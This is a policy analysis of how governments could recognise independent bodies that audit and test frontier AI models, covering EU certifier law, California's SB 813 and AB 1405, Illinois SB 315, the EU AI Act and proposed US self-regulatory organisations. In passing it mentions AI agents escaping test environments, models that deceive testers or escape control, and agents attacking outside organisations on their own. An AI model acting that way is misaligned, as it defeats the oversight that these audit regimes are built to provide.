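In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or check the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that certifiers exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients can sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's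 claim in June 2017.

French courts took longer and were more favourable to patients. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it (National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court revived the claims in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The outcome for women with the same implants and the same certifier could therefore depend on the country where they sued.

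A certifier that must act only when it has evidence of a problem has an incentive to inspect less. The EU changed this in its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of its products. An AI statute should similarly list the minimum checks, including a test of the version of a model that customers use, because a developer could send the body a safer one.

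### Why authorities find out late and act later

In all three cases, officials knew too little because they relied on what private bodies chose to look for and report. The FTC responded by demanding more detailed annual reports, but these still come from the organisation under review. The first were due in October 2025, so it is too early to judge their effect. Independent checks have a better record. Repeat measurements were part of the package of changes that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful.

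Withdrawing recognition can also become too disruptive. Removing ACICS abruptly in 2016 would have endangered federal aid for students at hundreds of colleges. The department's 18-month grace period limited the harm. But appeals, a lawsuit and a change of government delayed the result, while new students kept enrolling at ACICS colleges. Aristotle's removal took only months, probably because it was in a weak bargaining position and its members could apply to six other programmes.

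When a state recognises several bodies, it can remove one more easily, but companies can also choose the most lenient. A privacy programme that checks its members more thoroughly may have to charge more, and can lose them to a cheaper rival. PIP also chose its own certifier. The EU's 2017 regulation bars a manufacturer from applying to two certifiers for the same assessment at once, and makes it disclose earlier refusals. These rules make it easier to see when a manufacturer shops around, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier.

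The EU also made it harder to qualify as a certifier. Too few certifiers qualified in time, so in 2023 the EU had to give makers of older devices several more years to comply. For frontier AI, where very few organisations can do the testing, two or three recognised bodies, with a public agency assigning work to them, would be safer than a monopoly or an open market.

### A withdrawal procedure

Under EU medical device law, when a certifier loses its designation, any certificates it should not have granted end. Its other certificates stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the device has no known safety problem and another certifier agrees in writing to take responsibility for the device immediately and finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The EU AI Act has nearly the same rule for high-risk AI systems.

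An authority supervising an AI body could combine that rule with the lessons of ACICS. The periods below are suggestions.

1. The authority sends the body a written notice with its evidence, and the body has 30 days to reply. Members receive a summary, so that they can start looking for another assessor.
2. If the body can correct the fault, the authority sets conditions and a deadline of no more than 90 days, which it may extend once.
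3. If the fault could endanger the public, the authority immediately suspends the body's power to clear new models. (California's SB 813 also provides for suspending a verifier.) Officials recheck the riskiest models that the body has already cleared.
4. An official who did not run the investigation makes the final decision and publishes the reasons. The body can appeal once, and the appeal must end within 120 days. A suspension stays in force during the appeal, unlike the decision against ACICS.
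5. After withdrawal, clearances that the body granted improperly end at once. Other members can keep selling the models already on the market for nine months, on the conditions in the EU rule, but cannot use an old clearance to release a new model.
6. The body hands its test records to the authority. A reserve that it had to build up while it was recognised pays for this and for some of the repeat tests.

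A company should not have to pay a fine for the period when it relied in good faith on a clearance that looked valid. This protection should apply only if the company gave the body complete information, reported incidents promptly and had no reason to know that the clearance was unsound. The company would still have to fix any danger found in a repeat test, and stop supplying the model if it could not.

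The nine months would be useless if no other body could take over. The authority therefore needs the staff, or a standing contract with outside experts, to assess models itself for that long. Otherwise it will hesitate to withdraw recognition from a bad body, and the body's members will know this.

The protection should cover only public penalties, so the hospital with the wiped records could still sue the developer. The statute should also say whether the hospital could sue the body that cleared the model, since Schmitt spent years in court before learning that she could not sue the body in her case.

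## Recognition an AI safety body can obtain now

An AI safety body seeking official recognition at the end of 2026 would have few places to apply. California has a law on designating AI verifiers, but the state has until January 2028 to prepare an application process. The European Union recognises private standards and testing bodies for some AI products, but most of those arrangements don't cover frontier models.

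### What California will ask of an applicant

SB 813 adds five short sections to California's Government Code. The final votes were 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says it starts on 1 January. The Government Operations Agency then has a year to write the procedures.

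Section 8898 of the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics and methods to use. An AI auditor can be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation.

Under section 8898.1, an applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also show how it meets the agency's criteria and supply documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency will write the criteria, but must at least consider whether the applicant:

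- assesses the risks of an AI system and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so that money does not affect its judgment;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on that company or its affiliates.

The agency must consider these four points, but the law does not expressly bar it from designating an applicant that fails one. The law also does not require the agency to designate anyone. This is an improvement on the 2025 drafts, which required at least one designation even if every applicant was weak.

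An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rule prevents a bonus for a pass, but an IVO that fails a model may still lose the next year's fee, which is the problem that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. The agency could reduce the pressure to pass models by favouring applicants whose clients cannot choose or easily replace them.

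Section 8898.2 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers should only advise the agency, because being invited to a working group gives them no antitrust immunity.

Section 8898.3 requires each IVO to report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes to its application, governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO need not report how many models it assessed or how many failed, a gap similar to one in the FTC's old reporting rules for children's privacy programmes. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

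The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These have to take account of six kinds of problem:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
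- lapses in cybersecurity.

The law sets no time limit for a suspension case, does not provide for an appeal, and does not specify what happens to an IVO's earlier assessments after termination. A designation has no expiry date, whereas the 2025 drafts would have ended each one after three years unless the body applied again. Those drafts also listed obsolete methods as a ground for revocation. The agency should use its procedures to restore both provisions, if it can, because a test for frontier models may be out of date within months.

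### What designation is worth

Section 8898.4 makes designation one of the weakest forms of recognition. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a model. Nobody becomes liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the law. The state does not endorse any AI system, and the agency must publish a prominent statement saying so.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose the hospital with the wiped records sues in California. The developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never tested for this kind of attack. The court can still find the developer careless. Judges already treat industry custom much the same way, so the provision probably changes little beyond making it harder to keep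 an audit out of evidence.

Whether an audit counts under the provision depends on the standard the auditor used, so an audit by a firm without designation would count if it followed the right standard. It is unclear which standards qualify, because lawmakers removed a commission that was to publish them. The agency must now publish criteria for verifiers, and the working groups will help it identify standards. The agency could avoid years of argument by publishing a list of the standards that qualify.

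Designation may still be valuable outside court. A bank choosing between two models, or an insurer setting a premium, might trust an IVO's report more than a developer's own. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive she expected the laws to be a first step towards more audits being required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

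The five developers' association can obtain a weaker kind of acknowledgement before 2028. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A test that all five developers used would be a natural candidate for the last category. The Act requires developers to explain their approach, so it would not turn the test into law.

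### How certified developers lost their protection from lawsuits

The March 2025 version would have given developers much more. California's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, and a certificate would have been an affirmative defence, meaning a defendant who proved it would win. The defence would have covered claims for personal injury and property damage unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

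The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) uses an example to show how far the bill's protection from liability went. A company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The committee also warned that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards, and that the only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation.

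Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations that could qualify. That interest was a good reason to examine the qualifying conditions closely, though it does not make the proposal wrong. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill because independent bodies could update standards faster than government agencies.

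The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, opposed the defence, arguing that courts could already give credit for following good standards and that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier had set poor ones. Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, asked the bill's author to remove the defence. Business groups also opposed the bill, even though the defence would have helped many of their members. The California Chamber of Commerce found the bill's terms vague and objected to excluding industry from the certifiers, while TechNet, a technology lobby, preferred established international standards bodies.

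Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, gave up the defence in stages. In spring 2025 he replaced it with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with contrary evidence. The presumption no longer protected companies that merely used the model. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the January 2026 version contained no protection from liability. Fathom was still the bill's source at that stage, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

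California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that in July the Consumer Attorneys and the three advocacy groups were no longer on the list of opponents. TechNet still opposed the bill, warning that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing different frameworks. The Chamber wanted amendments because it doubted that the planned seven-member commission could master every sector that uses AI. The bill's author agreed that month to add the sentence saying that audits are relevant but not conclusive, and the commission was later removed from the bill.

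Lawmakers were right to remove the defence, which would have made victims bear the losses from whatever the certifiers missed. But without it, developers have much less reason to pay for an audit, particularly since a victim's lawyer can use an unfavourable one against them.

### Whether an industry-run body could qualify

The early drafts required the state to consider an applicant's independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". An association founded and funded by five developers would have had difficulty meeting this criterion, although *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, interpreted the 2025 bill as allowing financially independent industry consortia. The enacted law requires independence only from the company being assessed.

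Suppose first that the association has five directors, one from each developer, and that it assesses a model made by one of those developers. That company helps to manage its own assessor and pays a fifth of the assessor's budget. The association would almost certainly fail the requirement that it have no management dependence on the company. Excluding the company's director from the decision would help only a little, because the other four know that this director will later vote on their companies' models.

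Suppose that independent directors hold nine of 13 seats, the association employs its own testers, and members must keep paying for two years after they give notice. No single developer manages this body, so it would have a reasonable case for recognition. Its membership fees could still be a problem, because the law allows an assessed company to pay reasonable market rates, and a flat $10 million a year is hard to present as the market price of an assessment. The association could publish a price for each assessment and spend membership fees only on research.

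The association might also assess a sixth developer that never joined. It would be independent of that company in the law's sense, even if the company's five main rivals controlled the association. The agency would have to rely on the general criterion about conflicts of interest, and it should state in its own criteria that an IVO must also be independent of the assessed company's competitors.

The definitions also fit a testing body badly. An AI auditor is someone who conducts covered audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Testers who check whether a model can help to make a virus may never conduct such an audit. But under Section 8898.4, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register, so lawmakers probably meant to admit such testers.

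An association that the industry funds but does not control could therefore probably become an IVO, but one that the industry runs probably could not unless the agency wrote lenient criteria.

### California's register of AI auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Unlike this registration, designation as an IVO is optional.

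Any person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI for someone else can register without an examination. An auditor pays a fee and provides its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words and a written account of its procedures. The register will help customers find auditors, but a listing will not prove that an auditor is competent, and the agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

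The stricter requirements apply to each audit:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not audit a system, process or control that it helped to design or operate for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
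- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

The ban on auditing one's own work could apply to the five developers' association. If it designed a member's procedure for controlling access to dangerous models, another auditor would have to check that procedure. The 12-month rule would also limit its use of borrowed engineers. The rule on jobs is weaker than in a 2025 version, which barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, a tester can negotiate a job with a client the day after finishing an audit.

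AB 1405 gives licensed accountants deemed compliance, which means it treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and the content of reports if they follow their profession's rules. Those rules include the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private professional body. AB 1405 therefore already recognises an industry body's rules, though for accountancy rather than AI. Accountants know a lot about checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but few could judge whether a model has a dangerous ability, so an accounting firm would need to hire people who can.

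An ordinary audit report must include the results, the evidence for them and the limits of the audit, including any gaps in the auditor's access. Without that disclosure, a developer could advertise a clean report from an auditor who had seen very little. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving written notice and a chance to correct the fault or contest the removal. The agency must refer cases against accountants to the state accountancy board.

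The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may cover reasonable costs, but a register with few auditors would need either high fees or public funds.

### Illinois requires audits

As of July 2026, California was preparing to regulate AI auditors but had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems. Illinois took the opposite approach. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

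SB 315 covers developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and from 2028 they must hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must:

- say whether the developer substantially complied, and explain any material deviations;
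- assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority;
- describe the methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- name the people who did the work, and disclose their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the reports, and developers must publish summaries of the findings.

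Illinois recognises the audit more than the auditor. It appears to have no register, licence or designation for auditors, so any third party that follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" could do the work. A developer might even try to hire its own association. The association would have to disclose that relationship, and the Attorney General could question whether it was a third party, so the developer would be safer with an outside firm.

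The association could also gain influence through the phrase about generally accepted standards, without ever applying to the state. No settled standards exist yet for auditing frontier developers. If the association published a sound method and several audit firms adopted it, Illinois auditors might eventually have to follow it or explain why they had not.

An Illinois audit could still miss a dangerous model, because the auditor would report that a developer complied even if the framework it followed was weak. But the Illinois law will give auditors paying clients, which California's does not, and an organisation that gains experience in Illinois would have a stronger application when California begins to designate IVOs.

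### Three routes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives legal effect to private work through harmonised standards, codes of practice and notified bodies. These apply to different kinds of AI, and none offers general recognition to an industry's safety body.

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, AI developers can use the same presumption of conformity that toy makers already use. The five developers could send engineers to a European standards committee or offer their test as a draft, but they could not have their own association's standard recognised directly. The European Commission's first request for AI standards covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models.

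The committee writing those standards missed its original 2025 deadline. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. If the standards organisations do not produce the standards, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself, a power that FERC lacks over grid standards.

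For general-purpose models, the route now in use is a code of practice under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. Independent experts wrote the first code in a process that the European Commission's AI Office organised, with nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission and a board of member states found it adequate in August 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

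Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. This is somewhat less than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for standards. A developer that does not follow the code has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission checks compliance itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

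Industry can help write a code, but the Commission recognises the text and gives its writers no authority. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must generally use independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Doing this work does not make an evaluator an official body.

Notified bodies, the private certifiers that EU member states designate, hold the kind of recognition closest to what California plans. But their role in AI is mostly limited to assessing biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied harmonised standards, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check. Makers of most other high-risk systems do their own assessments. No notified body approves a frontier model as such.

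The independence conditions in Article 31 would also exclude the association of the five developers. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the company's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not represent companies that develop such systems. An association of developers exists to represent them, so it would have to create a separate organisation and give up control of it.

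### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

The accord therefore involves no legal recognition. Nobody designates the auditors, and their findings have no legal effect, so a company could still release a model that an auditor had reported as dangerous. In Forsyth's scheme, this arrangement is active encouragement without formal recognition.

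A company that ignores the accord may still face some legal risk. If it falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, the FTC or a state attorney general could sue it for deception. Such a lawsuit would punish only the false statement, and only after somebody discovered it. The accord would be more useful if the companies agreed to publish their auditors' names, terms of access and main findings, because outsiders could then notice when a company changed auditors after a bad report.

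### The instruments compared

One organisation could audit a developer for Illinois, act as the same developer's external auditor under the accord, and later apply in California. Each role has its own conditions, but a body that met the EU's rule on independence from competitors would have little trouble meeting the independence tests for the other roles.

| Instrument | Who recognises | Legal effect | Main conditions | Start date |
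|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Designation as an IVO; audits under an identified standard are relevant evidence in court | Expertise, managed conflicts, independence from the assessed company, no pay that depends on results | In force 1 January 2027; procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | Permission to sell and conduct covered audits | Registration, a fee and independence in each audit; accountants may follow their own profession's rules | 1 January 2029 |
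| Illinois SB 315 | No designating authority | The audit meets the developer's duty to have one | A third party that follows generally accepted auditing standards and discloses conflicts | 2028 |
| EU harmonised standards, Article 40 | European Commission | Presumption of conformity | One of three European standards organisations must write the standard | High-risk duties begin December 2027 or August 2028 |
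| EU code of practice, Article 56 | European Commission and a board of member states | Developers can rely on the code to show compliance | The Commission must find the text adequate; writers gain no authority | In use since August 2025; Commission fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU notified bodies, Article 31 | National authorities | Certificates that some high-risk systems need before sale | Competence, and independence from the maker and its competitors | Main demand from December 2027 |
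| White House accord | Nobody | None | Each company is to have an external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 |

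## Testing the US proposals for a recognised frontier AI body

No instrument available at the end of 2026 lets an industry-funded body stop a frontier model from going on sale across the United States. Several US proposals from that year would allow this, and most of them are modelled on FINRA. By early December the federal government had adopted none of them, and three of the largest developers were preparing to start their own body.

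### From a proposal in April to a stalled order

In April, Thomas proposed that the federal government regulate frontier AI through an SRO supervised by a public agency. In June, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal AI rules. Google adopted the FINRA structure in its framework and called the new body a FARO.

Also in June, the US government regulated frontier AI without a settled procedure. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

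On 14 July, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that would start as a voluntary scheme. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Under his plan, developers would at first voluntarily share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests that bear on national security. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and most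 of its money would come from industry. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The essay does not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. It also defines a frontier model by its scores on benchmarks that the body would choose, so the body would decide which companies it governed. Thomas proposes a safer arrangement in which the public agency makes that decision, because existing members could otherwise set the criteria to suit themselves.

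Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC has more experience supervising SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats.

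The three developers also wanted federal oversight at first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

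### The planned Standards Authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

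The body would tentatively be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define what the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments require in practice. The working group disagreed about whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had too few resources to test them thoroughly. As of late September, the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

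Some of the people the group reportedly considered have ties that a government would want to examine before recognising the body. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, was on a shortlist for chair and is an outside participant in the federal task force that may decide whether to support an industry body. Their connections could help the Authority get started, but would make it hard to present them as independent of both its founders and its likely supervisor.

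As of 4 December 2026, no reliable source had reported that the Authority had opened. The companies may still win some form of federal recognition for it, and some of their representatives reportedly hope to.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump set up the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might permit industry leaders to set up an SRO for safety and security standards.

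The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October, or 12 February if it began with the Force's first meeting on 15 October. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the recommendations should cover standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do.

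Members of the Super Intelligence Force have different views on industry bodies. Bessent is a member, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, one of the vice chairs, has said he would be deeply sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Trump also promised that the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

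The Force has worked mainly on incidents and the White House accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the first meeting created three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. None has the job of designing a standing regulator. Two Democratic members of Congress doubted that a task force could achieve much without legislation. By 4 December, the Force had made no public recommendation for or against an SRO.

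### One SRO for every frontier developer

Thomas's design of 30 July is the most detailed of the proposals. Congress would bind every organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (100 trillion trillion arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold. A start-up above it would be a full member with a vote. Because the threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than the danger it poses, the supervising agency would eventually replace it with a test of capability. Until then, the agency could designate a company that had clearly arranged its affairs to stay below the threshold.

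The supervising agency would grow out of CAISI. It would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no experience as a regulator. The agency would approve the SRO's rules and budget, could veto new directors, and could punish developers or the SRO itself. Independent directors would have a narrow majority on the SRO's board.

Thomas would give the agency both FERC's power to demand a standard and the SEC's power to write one. If AI agents escaped from a developer's test environment, for example, the agency could ask the SRO for a containment rule within 60 days. If the SRO returned a rule too vague to enforce, the agency could issue its own. It would have to give reasons, take public comment and keep to subjects listed in the statute, and a court could review the rule. This would close a gap in electricity regulation, where FERC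 cannot write the standard itself.

Developers would have to pass the SRO's safety tests before they deployed a model, even if only their own employees would use it. Enforcement staff would also examine how developers chose their data, trained their models and monitored them after release. The SRO could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use. Each developer would name safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to approve a model's tests. The risk of losing that licence would give them a personal reason not to approve an unsafe model.

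Foreign developers would have no vote. American cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the version sold in the United States. The agency would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests, and a company using one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still obtain an unapproved model.

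He also concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as industry funding, high salaries and quicker rule-making. He replies that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator but has repeatedly done so through SROs. This is a persuasive description of Congress, but an SRO would solve only part of the staffing problem, because the supervising agency would still need people able to tell when the SRO's engineers were wrong, and it would have to hire them on government pay.

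### Several smaller bodies under existing agencies

The Cato Institute likes the idea of private experts but thinks a single SRO would be a mistake. It argues that an organisation that wrote the tests and investigated, judged and punished developers would have so much power that the government would keep adding controls, as it did with securities regulation after 1975. Eventually the SRO would work like an ordinary federal agency.

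It proposes that Congress charter several specialised bodies instead, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were powerful enough to need testing and set minimum standards for all the bodies. A company whose model only designed proteins would not have to satisfy the cyber body.

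The private bodies could test, audit and issue provisional certificates, but an agency would have to decide on, or promptly review, any compulsory disclosure, penalty or ban on release. This division fits the American court decisions better than Thomas's does, because a public official acts before the harshest measures apply.

The plan suits specialised models better than general ones. A frontier model can write malware and answer questions about biological viruses, so its developer would have to deal with several bodies and several agencies. No existing agency is obviously responsible for a model that deceives its testers or escapes their control. The Cato Institute would have CAISI handle questions that span several subjects, but calls them a small class. That class looks much larger after a summer in which AI agents attacked outside organisations on their own.

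The other weakness is competition among testers, since developers may look for the most lenient one. The Cato Institute would limit this through CAISI's minimum requirements, cross-audits and published figures on each tester's performance. It can also fairly reply that a single SRO with a bad test would make the same mistake on every model in the country, whereas a second tester might notice it.

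### Government control instead of self-regulation

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that he suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Amodei heads one of the companies behind the planned Standards Authority, and this is an admission that a voluntary body would not be enough.

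David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while a company with many small custom models cannot. His objection applies equally to a compulsory SRO. Supporters of regulation answer that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify. A high threshold and publicly funded tests would meet much of the objection, but the threshold would leave some of those smaller models unexamined.

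Ramzanali and Lenhart go further and call for a new expert agency. They compare a quick fix such as a FINRA for AI to a shortcut in software, which saves time at first but makes every later change harder. Rules for a few frontier developers would leave out the cloud, data and search businesses that AI depends on. Their agency would therefore cover competition and data protection as well as safety tests.

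The SRO's defenders have a good reply about expertise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging the developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart can answer that they want a new agency, but Thomas warns that a new independent agency could take years to set up. Giving their agency all those tasks at once would probably delay it further. Starting with an agency that can only test models and stop releases might be quicker.

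Other critics object to industry control in any form. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the laboratories on similar grounds. Some direct evidence supports their view. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them. The statement is more believable because METR has more to lose than to gain by making it.

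The strongest argument for the planned Standards Authority is that it can start without waiting for Congress. Congress could later make its tests compulsory. It did this with NERC's voluntary standards, but only after a major blackout.

### One failed test under four arrangements

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 12 May, testers report that the model broke into a simulated company network in six of 20 attempts, when the pass mark allows two. The developer objects that the testers had switched off a filter that blocks such attacks for ordinary customers. The testers reply that criminals often find ways around filters. A rival that belongs to no association plans to release a similar model in the same week.

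If the only authority is the five developers' contract, the developer can ignore the result and risk expulsion and the $20 million payment. The other four can ask an emergency arbitrator to order a delay and then ask a court to enforce the order. A request for a 30-day delay for a second test would have a fair chance if the contract already allowed for such a delay. The arbitral panel would then decide whether the filter should have been on, and a court would not normally reconsider that finding. The rival can still release its model regardless.

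A California IVO could not delay the release. SB 813 gives the developer no appeal against a test result, though the developer could publish its objections or hire another IVO. The failed test would matter mostly in a later lawsuit, where a victim could use it as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. A victim suing a rival that never hired an IVO would have no IVO report to use.

California may strengthen this arrangement. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that an expert panel recommended in November that the state license IVOs and consider choosing which one examines each developer. The panel also wanted officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. That power might not cover an unreleased model that had only failed a test. Governor Newsom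 has sped up the laws on auditors, so designation could begin before the statutory deadline of January 2028.

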